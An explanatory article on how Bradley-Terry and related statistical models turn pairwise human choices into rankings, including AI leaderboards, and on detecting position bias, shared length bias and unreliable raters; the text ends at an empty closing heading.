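# Detecting and correcting rater bias in rankings built from pairwise human comparisons

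## How paired choices become a ranking, and how bias enters it

In a pairwise comparison, a person, called the rater, looks at two items and picks the better one. The items can be essays, photographs, samples of roast pork or answers from two AI models. A statistical model turns many such choices into one score per item, and the scores give a ranking. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses that include chess, wine tasting, university rankings, educational assessment and the development of language models.

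The most visible current use is the public leaderboard for AI models. On Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question and receives answers from two models whose names the site hides until the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

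Developers also train AI models on paired choices. They collect people's picks between two answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts which answer a person would pick, and then train the AI model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. A small group can supply a lot of this data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a dataset from the AI company Anthropic holds about 339,000 conversations from 143 people. If those people favor something other than quality, such as longer answers, the reward model's scores will reflect that preference as well as quality.

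### Why people compare instead of grading

Grading requires a common standard, which a crowd of raters lacks. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Arena because they found it hard to set a consistent rubric across many users. Ralph Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, came to the method from taste testing, which has no natural measuring scale and where tasters tire if they judge many samples at once.

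Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, explain that a rater who labels an online comment as toxic or not toxic judges its perceived toxicity against a personal threshold. A strict rater and a lenient one can therefore perceive the same toxicity but give different labels. When each of them compares two comments instead, the threshold doesn't affect the choice, because it applies equally to both. Comparing also seems to be easier. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, cite a 2008 experiment in which people compared faster than they graded, and agreed with one another more when comparing.

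A bias towards one of the two items does not cancel out in this way. Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated 100 raters and 512 items, some of which had an irrelevant feature that most raters marked down. Comparisons gave less biased labels than a majority vote over three absolute labels per item, but some bias remained. Both methods estimate how the average rater perceives an item, and that perception was already biased.

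### The models of 1927 and 1952

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may choose differently each time. He supposed that each look produces an impression of how good a sample is, that the impressions of one sample scatter around a typical value in a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The share of choices each sample wins then gives the distance between their typical values. In his simplest case, where all samples have the same scatter and the two impressions are independent, a sample that wins 60% of the time has a typical value about 0.36 standard deviations above its rival's.

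In 1952, Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry published the model that most later work uses. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it for chess in the late 1920s, but they arrived at it independently. Their model replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a score. Let d be A's score minus B's score. Then

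P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give d = 0 and a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and if one takes their natural logarithm the formula becomes a straight line:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = d

A score difference is therefore a log-odds, and these differences add. If A is 0.4 above B and B is 0.3 above C, then A is 0.7 above C and should beat it 67% of the time, even if no rater has compared A with C. Bradley and Terry wrote the model with positive "strengths", which are e raised to the score. In that form, the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths.

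The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score changes no probability. The votes therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, and the analyst has to choose it, for example by setting one item's score to zero.

Leaderboards usually print the scores on the scale of the Elo system, the rating method used in chess. With D as the gap in points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

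A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, or a 91% chance. One unit of d equals about 174 points. Arena first used Elo's procedure, which adjusts both competitors' scores after each vote, so the results depend on the order of the votes. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with a Bradley-Terry fit, which they judged better for statistical estimation.

### Estimating the scores

The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the scores under which the actual votes would have been most probable. For each vote, take the model's probability that the winner beats the loser, and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood. Software works with its logarithm, which is a sum over all votes:

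log-likelihood = Σ ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(winner's score − loser's score)))]

The program adjusts the scores until no further change increases the sum. Each item's expected number of wins under the model then equals its actual number of wins. Bradley points out that, given how often raters compared each pair, the fit uses only each item's total number of wins. This matters for bias because two items that faced the same opponents the same number of times and won equally often receive the same score, even if one won by being correct and the other by being long.

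A taste test that Bradley works through shows the method on real data. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product, and nobody compared the third variant with the fourth. The second variant won 205 of its 261 comparisons. The fitted strengths, which add up to 1, were 0.52 for the second variant, 0.23 for the third, 0.14 for the fourth and 0.11 for the first. From these one can predict that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time. Such a prediction is possible as long as the comparisons link all the items, so that no group of items stands entirely apart from the rest. (The basic model has no place for ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) names extensions that add them, the earliest from 1967.)

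### Noise, unreliable raters and bias

Suppose A is better than B and wins 60% of the votes. The other 40% are mostly noise, meaning random error in individual choices. The model accounts for this noise, which averages out as votes accumulate.

Less reliable raters add more noise to the votes. Some raters on paid platforms answer at random to finish quickly. If a third of all votes on A and B were random, A's share would fall from 60% to about 57%. A would still lead, but the gap would look smaller than it is. A rater who deliberately picks the worse item distorts the result more. The methods for raters of unequal quality, which date from 2013, deal with both kinds of rater.

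Bias is error with a consistent direction. A rater may favour the item on the left (an order effect, which has its own corrections) or the longer answer. Collecting more votes from that rater does not remove the bias, but one such rater has little effect in a large crowd. Suppose one rater in a hundred leans toward B by 0.6 on the score scale, and all raters cast the same number of votes. A's share of the votes then drops from 59.9% to 59.7%. About two-thirds of the raters would need the same lean for A and B to tie.

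How raters' leans affect the ranking depends on whether they cancel out across raters. Narimanzadeh and colleagues describe each rater as giving some weight to every feature of an item, including features that should be irrelevant. An irrelevant feature adds random error if its weights average zero across raters, and bias if they don't. Here, "shared bias" means the second case, in which all or most raters lean in the same direction.

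Raters can also disagree without anyone being biased. In a small example Bradley gives from the 1952 work, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Pork from diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge, but won seven of ten with the second and came first. The pooled votes put diet 2 on top and showed no significant difference among the diets, while a separate test found significant disagreement between the judges. It would be odd to call either judge's preference wrong, since they had different tastes, which the pooled ranking concealed.

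Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. Narimanzadeh and colleagues define the truth as the crowd's average perception, excluding the influence of features that the researcher has decided should not count. A liking for long answers is a legitimate part of the result if a leaderboard is meant to show which answers visitors enjoy, but a bias if it is meant to show which answers are correct. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in its weekly summary of the Arena tables, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), that they reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. Many readers probably treat them as a measure of ability anyway.

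In 1927, Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments unless "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen" divided the group. Such a division can distort the bell curve, which an analyst can detect. Bradley found in food testing that when the model fitted badly, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked and that may have swayed the tasters. But a prejudice that everyone holds equally can shift the whole curve along the scale without distorting it, in which case the model fits as well as it did before.

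### A shared bias that reverses the order

Suppose AI model A's true quality is 0.4 above model B's on the score scale. Raters who judged quality alone would choose A in 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) of their votes, or about 60%. Now suppose B writes longer answers, and every rater's preference for length is worth 0.6 in B's favour. Votes depend on apparent scores, which are true quality plus any shared bias, so A's apparent score relative to B's is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A's expected share falls to 1 / (1 + e^(0.2)), or about 45%, and B takes first place.

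Raters' preference for longer answers changes the gap between the two models' scores only because one model writes longer answers than the other. If their answers were equally long, the preference would add the same amount to both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

More votes make matters worse. The standard error of a vote share, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the expected share and n the number of votes. With p = 0.45:

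| | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected share | 45% | 45% |
| Standard error | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Typical 95% interval | 35% to 55% | 44% to 46% |
| Chance that A still comes out ahead | about 14% | practically zero |

At 100 votes the interval includes 50%, so a careful analyst would call the contest undecided, and luck might even produce the right order. At 10,000 votes the interval is narrow and lies wholly on the wrong side. The true 60% is outside it in both cases. Nothing in the two vote totals would alert the analyst, since a pair with no bias and a true difference of −0.2 would produce the same ones. (How far larger sets of comparisons can separate the two explanations is a question with a mathematical answer of its own.)

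Arena's *FAQ* says that more votes make the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes do reduce noise, and they may also better represent the site's users, but they do not correct a bias that those users share. The rank spread beside each model, which gives the best and worst rank it could have, comes from the confidence intervals and so covers only statistical uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues compute their intervals with a method that stays valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but the intervals are still for the apparent score. They also found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is decent evidence against mere carelessness but weaker evidence against a taste that both groups share.

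The intervals on the real leaderboard are already narrow. The 7 September issue of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed one model at 1507 ± 5 points on 27,189 votes and another at 1505 ± 4 on 72,099. The gaps between the leading models are also small. In the week to 22 November, according to IT之家, the top three stood at 1527, 1520 and 1513. A seven-point lead corresponds to a 51% chance of winning. A shared bias much smaller than 0.6 (about 104 points) could change that order. A bias that turns an even contest into 52 against 48 is worth 14 points, which is the gap between first and third place.

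## Correcting for the order of presentation, from 1969

Position bias is a tendency to pick an item because of its position, regardless of its content. Market researchers encountered it early because consumers in product tests usually taste one food, clear their palate, and then taste the other. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, a paper on the site of the polling company Ipsos, lists R. Day's 1969 article "Position bias in paired product tests" among the early reports. The same paper traces the first measurement of a related effect to 1951, when Payne reported that an answer option in a questionnaire gained an average of six percentage points when it was near the top of the list rather than in the middle.

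Statisticians were already allowing for the order of presentation when Day wrote. Bradley credits Scheffé (1952) with an analysis of variance that accounts for order, and Harris (1957) with a version of Thurstone's model that also does so. Extensions of the Bradley-Terry model to account for order followed in 1975 and 1977.

Position bias is easier to deal with than most other biases because the experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing either one. Length bias is harder to isolate because making an answer longer changes the answer.

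### An order term in the model

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Paired comparison model*, describes the extension that Beaver and Gokhale published in 1975. It uses the positive strengths of the original Bradley-Terry model, here a for item A and b for item B, and adds a quantity δ to the strength of whichever item comes first:

P(A beats B when A is first) = (a + δ) / (a + b)

P(A beats B when B is first) = (a − δ) / (a + b)

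If each item comes first half the time, δ cancels exactly and A wins a / (a + b) of the comparisons, as in the ordinary model. But δ cannot be larger than the smaller of the two strengths, or some probabilities would exceed 1. Each pair also has its own δ, so ten items need 45.

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver multiplied the strength of the first item by a factor instead, using the same factor for every pair. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, set out both forms and note that the multiplication becomes an addition on the logarithmic scale. With d as A's score minus B's score and g as the order effect,

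ln [P / (1 − P)] = d + g when A is first

ln [P / (1 − P)] = d − g when B is first

Here P is the chance that A wins. A positive g favors the item presented first, and a negative g favors the second. The model has only one extra parameter for the whole dataset, which maximum likelihood can estimate along with the scores. At the solution, the expected number of wins for items presented first equals the actual number.

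An order effect of 0.5 raises the first item's chance of being preferred from 50% to 62% when the two items are equally good. If the first item is 3 points better on the score scale, the same effect raises its chance only from 95.3% to 97.1%. The model therefore gives position the most influence in close contests, which is probably right for raters who are tired or undecided. However, it still assumes that g is the same for strong and weak items. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) calls this an important limitation and gives chess, where White moves first, as one example. In comparisons of AI answers, the equivalent would be a g that differs between a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones.

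### Why random order protects the ranking

Take again an AI model A whose quality is 0.4 above B's, and suppose raters lean toward the first answer by 0.5.

| Order of presentation | A's expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| Any order, if raters had no position bias | 59.9% |
| A always first | 71.1% |
| A always second | 47.5% |
| Each first half the time | 59.3% |

B would take the lead if A always came second, but A keeps it when the order is balanced. An analyst who ignores order would then estimate a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.4. The estimate is slightly low because the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so A gains 11.2 percentage points from going first but loses 12.4 from going second.

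Under this model, no value of g can reverse the ranking of A and B if each is shown first equally often. A's average share is above one half exactly when A wins more often when shown first than B does when shown first. On the log-odds scale, this means d + g > g − d, which holds whenever d is positive. The same is true for a longer list if every pair is compared equally often in both orders, because an item's expected number of wins then rises with its score, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their wins in such a design. The preference for long answers in the earlier example reversed the ranking because it favored B in every comparison.

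A large order effect still makes A's lead harder to detect, though. If g were 3, A's share under balanced order would fall to 51.8%, and showing that A is ahead would take roughly 30 times as many votes as with no position bias. Analysts can avoid much of this increase by using the order of presentation. In *Paired Comparisons with Order-Effects* (1973), Schaafsma imagined tasters who each try two brands of brandy in an order decided by a coin toss. Analysts usually keep only the brand each taster preferred, and Schaafsma showed that this discards relevant information. With g at 3, A wins 96.8% of the comparisons in which it comes first, while B wins 93.1% of those in which B comes first. An analyst who compares these two rates needs only about a fifth of the votes that the pooled total requires. With g at 0.5, the comparison reduces the votes needed by only about 6%, so using the order makes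 little difference when position bias is mild.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, reached a similar conclusion for AI judges, and their mathematics applies equally to people. They had the judges compare items on several features and fitted a model with one position term for all the features. Because they had randomized the order, the items' scores barely changed when they refitted the model with a separate position term for each feature.

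Random order is now common practice. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes human evaluations with 800 samples and an average of 65 raters, in which the company shuffled the two answers "to avoid positional bias". Shuffling spreads the effect of the bias over both models but leaves the raters as biased as before. Chance also leaves a small imbalance, since random order would usually put a given model first between 372 and 428 times in 800 comparisons. With the numbers used above, even 428 would raise A's share by less than one percentage point.

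This protection depends on both items gaining the same amount from coming first. Suppose B is a very sweet drink that makes whatever follows it taste bland, so that B gains 1.0 from going first while A gains nothing. A then wins 59.9% of the time from first place and 35.4% from second, or 47.7% on average, so B takes the lead despite the balanced order. The analyst can't correct for this using only the votes on these two drinks, because they give two win rates and there are three unknowns: the quality gap and the two order effects. This is perhaps less of a worry for text on a screen than for food.

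### One position term for each rater

A single g describes a lean that everyone has. Paid online work often has a different problem, in which most raters are careful and a few click the same side again and again to finish quickly. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, therefore gave every rater a separate position term:

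choice = left item's score − right item's score + rater's position term + noise

The model is an ordinary linear regression, unlike the logistic Bradley-Terry model, with each choice coded as +1 for left and −1 for right. A positive term for a rater means that the rater leans left. Xu and colleagues call raters "bad" if they always click one side without looking, and "ugly" if they do so only when a pair is confusing or they are tired. "Bad" raters are easy to catch by inspection, but "ugly" raters are harder to spot because they judge clear pairs normally.

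The method assumes that most position terms are exactly zero. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that items are placed at random, so a careful rater has no reason to favor a side. They find the exceptions with the LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the position terms. Under a heavy penalty, every term is zero. As the penalty falls, terms become nonzero one by one, generally starting with the raters with the strongest evidence of bias. The LASSO also shrinks the terms it selects, so Xu and colleagues also tried inverse scale space, which selects terms in much the same way without shrinking them. The two methods flagged the same raters in the real datasets.

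The assumption would be wrong for a crowd in which nearly everyone leans slightly left. A shared order term suits that case better, and random order already limits the damage. (The 2019 model factorBT, which also covers position, lets each rater respond to several features at once.)

### Deciding how many raters to flag

As the penalty falls, the LASSO eventually gives almost every rater a position term, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Xu and colleagues aim for a chosen false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the raters the method flags. At a rate of 10%, about 10 of 100 flagged raters should have no position bias. The rate doesn't limit how many biased raters the method misses.

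Nobody knows which flags are mistakes, so Xu and colleagues estimate the number of mistakes with knockoffs, a technique that Barber and Candès published in 2015. The regression represents each rater by a column of numbers, with a 1 for every comparison that rater made and a 0 for all the others. For each column, the program builds an artificial partner, the knockoff, which has the same correlations as the real column with the items and with the other raters' columns. The program builds the knockoff without using the raters' choices, so the knockoff cannot carry any position bias. The program then runs the selection on the real columns and the knockoffs together.

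If a rater has no position bias, the real column and its knockoff are equally likely to enter the model first. If the rater is biased, the real column should enter early and before its knockoff. The program gives each rater a number whose absolute value is larger the earlier either column entered. The number is positive if the real column entered first and negative if the knockoff did.

Unbiased raters are as likely to get a large negative number as a large positive one, so the count of large negative numbers estimates how many unbiased raters have large positive ones. If 30 raters have numbers above some threshold and 3 have numbers equally far below zero, about 3 of the 30, or 10%, are probably unbiased raters mistaken for biased ones. The program chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this percentage within the target.

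Xu and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which adds 1 to the count of negative numbers, keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target. The plain version guarantees this only for a slightly smaller quantity. Both need at least twice as many comparisons as raters, plus one for each item, which most crowdsourced datasets easily meet. The original theory also assumes normally distributed errors, which choices coded as +1 or −1 do not have, so simulations are a useful check.

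After the selection, Xu and colleagues remove the knockoffs and fit the scores again by least squares, with a position term only for the flagged raters. This keeps the flagged raters' votes but removes their average lean. The approach seems sensible for a rater who sometimes leans left, because the remaining variation in their choices still reflects the items. But if a rater clicked left every time, no variation remains, and the refit in effect treats all their comparisons as ties. This pulls the scores slightly closer together, so dropping such raters would be cleaner.

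### How the method performed

The simulation had 16 items in a known order and 150 raters. A hundred of the raters had no position bias but made random errors in 10% to 40% of their choices, depending on the run. For the other 50, position disturbed 10% to 40% of the choices. The target was for 10% of flagged raters to be flagged wrongly. Over 100 runs for each combination of settings, the average for inverse scale space was between 9.7% and 12.6%. The method found on average between 48.4 and 50 of the 50 biased raters, and the LASSO did about equally well. In a typical run, inverse scale space would flag around 56 people, six of them wrongly.

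The slight overshoot is consistent with the plain version's weaker guarantee. The detection rate is impressive, but the simulated raters largely matched the model's assumptions, and two-thirds of them had no position bias.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method, again with a 10% target, to four sets of real comparisons. They report the image-quality results for one reference picture and its 15 distorted versions, and say that the results for the other 14 reference pictures were similar.

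| Question put to raters | Items | Raters | Comparisons | Raters flagged | Flagged raters who used only one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 30 | 94 | 14,011 | 17 | 3 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 490 | 346 | 8,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Which image has better quality? | 16 per picture | 342 over all pictures | 52,043 over all pictures | 20 for one picture | 13 |
| Which college is more attractive? | 261 | 340 | 8,823 | 36 | 18 |

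The corrected ranking can be checked only in the age task, where the true ages were known. The 17 flagged raters had made about 12% of the comparisons. One clicked left 191 times and right 9 times, while another clicked left 90 times and right 270 times. The correction changed the order only of some photographs with similar scores, roughly as one would expect if the random placement had already protected larger score gaps from the bias. Xu and colleagues found that the new order agreed better with the true ages in the groups of similarly scored photographs they examined.

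In the image-quality task, all 20 flagged raters favored the left side, and 13 of them never chose the right side. Xu and colleagues checked the crowdsourcing platform and found that this happened because the left button was selected by default, so a lazy rater could submit an answer without choosing one. Changing the form so that nothing is selected in advance would fix this with less work than any statistical correction, and would avoid wasting votes.

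The flags in the college data are more doubtful. One of the 36 flagged raters had made a single comparison, and another had made two. No method can establish a habit from one click. Some flags must be mistakes under a 10% target, and these two look like good candidates. A rater at the other extreme clicked left 253 times and right 324 times. That 56% lean to the right is fairly strong evidence of bias over 577 choices, though it would mean little over 20.

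### Why counting clicks is not enough

Xu and colleagues use two raters from the reading task to show how the method differs from the simpler approach of flagging anyone whose share of left clicks passes some limit. Raters 57 and 69 each made six comparisons and clicked left every time, but the method flagged only rater 69.

The difference comes from which texts they chose. Rater 57's choices agreed with the overall ranking in five cases out of six, so the text on the left was usually the harder one, which is enough to explain the clicks. Rater 69's choices agreed in three out of six, the average for someone who ignored the texts. The position term accounts only for what the item scores don't explain, which is much more for rater 69.

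Chance makes a simple limit unreliable for raters with few votes. An unbiased rater who sees randomly placed items has a 1 in 64 chance of clicking left six times in a row. If all 346 raters in the reading task had been unbiased and had made six comparisons each, about five would have clicked left every time.

Because the method compares each rater's choices with the overall ranking, a rater with unusual tastes may appear to have a position bias if the items they prefer happen to be on the left. It is also possible that Rater 57 clicked left without reading and agreed with the ranking by chance. Six comparisons are too few to tell. To check a particular rater, a researcher could show that person some of the same pairs again with the sides swapped.

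### Position effects among human voters in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of AI models suggest that position bias among human raters is small, at least on average. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people compared spoken answers from AI systems, and 1,602 comparisons remained after quality checks. The raters chose the top answer 49.1% of the time (95% interval 46.4% to 51.9%), which is consistent with no position bias. An average effect as large as 0.5 is very unlikely, because raters would then choose the top answer about 62% of the time when the answers were evenly matched.

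A much larger sample comes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena for AI models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that the model in position A won 49.94% of 137,293 votes with a clear winner, and between 49.6% and 50.7% in each of the site's four ways of pairing models. They describe this as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published dataset. Some of the balance may therefore come from how the dataset was put together, which makes the result weaker evidence about the voters than the sample size suggests.

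In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid and trained raters favored option B when judging how well AI models handled social situations. Of their 17,676 votes, 43.6% went to B and 39.2% to A, with the rest going to "both good" or "both poor". Among votes with a winner, B's share was 52.7%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the votes are not independent because at least three people judged each pair. If the answers in the two positions were equally good on average, the order effect was about 0.11 in favor of B.

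Wang and colleagues call the effect mild. With balanced order, it would shrink the gap between two close models by less than 1%. But it would be worth about 18 Elo points to a model that always appeared as option B, which is more than the gap between first and third place on Arena in late November 2026. A mild position bias can therefore decide the top ranks if a site doesn't shuffle the order of the responses.

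An average near 50% also doesn't show that individual raters are unbiased, because those who favor the left side and those who favor the right cancel out in the total. Among the flagged raters in the college data, 12 had clicked only left and 6 only right. Finding such raters requires a term for each rater, or at least a separate count.

Raw counts can also suggest a bias that isn't there. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion, compared how often AI models and human raters picked the first of two persuaders. The order was random in the full test, but the correct answer came second in most cases the human raters saw. A careful rater would therefore have picked the second persuader more often, so *PerSo* advises caution in interpreting the human figures. An order term avoids this problem when the same items appear in both positions, because the statistical model then estimates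 the difference in quality and the effect of position together.

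## Weighting raters by reliability, from 2013

A position term can identify raters who favor one side of the screen, but not those who click at random or who misread the question and keep choosing the worse item. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) addressed both cases in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* by estimating each rater's reliability from the votes. Their method, CrowdBT, extends the Bradley-Terry model and is still a common baseline.

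### How CrowdBT works

CrowdBT gives each rater a quality η between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. Let p be the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B. Then

P(rater picks A over B) = η·p + (1 − η)·(1 − p)

The formula is easier to read after some rearranging:

P − ½ = (2η − 1)·(p − ½)

A rater's quality, η, therefore determines how far the rater's choices shift from an even split, and in which direction. Suppose p is 60%. A rater with η = 1 picks A 60% of the time, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. A rater with η = 0.5 picks A 50% of the time whatever the scores are, so this rater's votes have no effect on the ranking. A rater with η = 0 picks A only 40% of the time. The program in effect counts each of this rater's votes for A as a vote for B, so once η is known, the votes are as informative as a perfect rater's.

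The scores and the rater qualities η depend on each other, so CrowdBT alternates between estimating the two. It starts by setting every η to 1, which gives an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the η that makes each rater's votes most probable, which is high for raters who mostly agree with the current scores. Next it holds the qualities fixed and refits the scores, and it repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. In a close contest, a vote from a rater with quality η affects the scores 2η − 1 times as much as a perfect rater's vote, which is 80% as much at η = 0.9 and 20% as much at η = 0.6.

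### The same votes with the ranking reversed

Now reverse the sign of every score, so that the best item becomes the worst. Each p turns into 1 − p. If every η also turns into 1 − η, the formula becomes

(1 − η)·(1 − p) + η·p

which is what it was before. A crowd of mostly honest raters with one ranking and a crowd of mostly perverse raters with the opposite ranking predict exactly the same votes. Statisticians say that the direction of the ranking is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind could determine it. The method has to assume that most raters are honest, and starting every η at 1 is how CrowdBT builds the assumption in.

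Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when the assumption is wrong. They had 100 raters compare 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, with ten raters per pair, and measured the share of all item pairs that each method put in the right order. They also tried setting each rater's initial η from five "gold" pairs whose correct order they knew.

| Average rater quality | Bradley-Terry | CrowdBT, every η starts at 1 | CrowdBT, η starts from five gold pairs |
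|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

At an average quality of 0.33, CrowdBT without gold pairs got 10.9% of the pairs right. Reversing its ranking would have got 89.1% right, almost as many as with gold pairs, so CrowdBT had found mostly the right order but reversed it. At an average of exactly 0.5, it got the direction right without gold pairs, but this was probably luck, because good and bad raters balance in that simulation.

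Most real crowds are better than this. In the main test on people, 624 raters made 12,728 comparisons of documents by reading difficulty, and Chen and colleagues checked the results against known grade levels. CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the Bradley-Terry model. The gain is modest, as one would expect when CrowdBT rated about half the raters as perfect.

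Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, used the same reading data. They measured agreement with the true levels by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The Bradley-Terry model reached 0.340, CrowdBT reached 0.354, and the best of their models with a reliability for each rater reached 0.375. They also proved that, with enough data, modelling reliability gives more precise scores whenever raters differ in reliability. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that the votes are independent given the true scores and the raters' reliabilities. A bias that raters share violates the independence assumption.

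### Later models of rater quality

The newer methods differ mainly in what they take an unreliable rater to be. In CrowdBT, a rater with η = 0.8 gets about one comparison in five wrong even when one item is far better. This suits someone who sometimes clicks without looking. Other models multiply the score gap d by a rater's precision γ:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γd))

Here mistakes become rare as the gap widens, which fits a rater who is careful but has trouble seeing small differences. With γ = 0.5, a rater picks the better item 88% of the time at a gap of 4 and 98% at a gap of 8.

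Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fitted this model to human votes from Chatbot Arena. The model has the same problem with direction, because reversing the signs of all scores and precisions leaves γd unchanged. When they fitted it from five random starting points without a further constraint, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its reverse. They fixed the direction by requiring the precisions to add up to 1, which they justified by assuming that most raters vote responsibly.

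The improvement on real votes was small. The model gave a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss 75.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the same model without rater precisions. The method is also hard to use on a public site, because few people vote often enough for a useful estimate of their precision. The original set held 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, but Liu and colleagues kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 raters and 4,321 votes.

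Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, went back to the careless rater. In their model, BBQ, a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(rater picks A over B) = q·p + (1 − q)·½

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives q·(p − ½), so q corresponds to CrowdBT's 2η − 1. BBQ is in effect CrowdBT with η confined to the range from 0.5 to 1. This removes the reversed solution, because no rater can be modeled as worse than chance. However, if a rater always picks the worse item, BBQ can only discount their answers, while CrowdBT can extract information from them.

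BBQ estimates the probability that the rater was judging, not flipping the coin, for each vote. If a rater with q = 0.8 makes a choice that had a 90% chance under the current scores, the probability of a real judgment is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. If the choice had only a 10% chance, the probability is 44%. BBQ uses these probabilities to weight the votes when it next fits the scores. Each rater's new q is the average of their probabilities, adjusted by a prior, which is an initial assumption about plausible values (here, that raters are mostly careful). After each round, the estimates fit the votes and the prior at least as well as before.

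All the tests used votes from human raters, except for a simulation that checked the uncertainty estimates. In the most informative test, 112 people compared images from 28 compression methods. Fifty of them had passed checks of their eyesight and display, and the other 62 had not been screened. Aczel and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the raters and counted how often each model put the official winner of a compression contest first.

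| Raters | Bradley-Terry with a prior | CrowdBT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

These gains look large, but there are several reasons for caution. The rankings as a whole hardly differed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.921 for all three models on the full set of raters. The "CrowdBT" in the table is a simplified version from Google Research. A further check by Aczel and colleagues is more awkward for the method. When they gave the unweighted model a stronger prior, which pulls the scores closer together, it named the right winner in 99.5% of resamples, at a small cost to the rest of the ranking. Much of BBQ's advantage at the top may therefore have little to do with weighting raters. (Two of the three researchers worked at the time for Mabyduck, a company that sells such evaluations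 and paid for the image study.)

Screening the raters improved accuracy at least as much as any of the models did. With the 50 screened raters, even the unweighted model was right 98.9% of the time, which left little room for BBQ to improve.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the formula with γ to AI judges in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. The mathematics is the same for human judges. They prove that the votes determine the scores only up to a shift and a change of scale, and that the scale factor may be negative, which reverses the ranking. They rule out this reversal by requiring every γ to be positive, and so assume that every judge does better than chance.

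Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten AI judges compare 20 models on Chatbot Arena conversations, and checked the results against a ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.996 with weighting and 0.970 without. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although its score of 0.728 was practically tied with Claude-v1's 0.725. They also report that weighting made the confidence intervals 5.4% narrower and so the scores more precise. The gain in precision is doubtful, because the range from the top score to the bottom one shrank by 32%, so the intervals became wider relative to that range.

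### Finding errors through cycles

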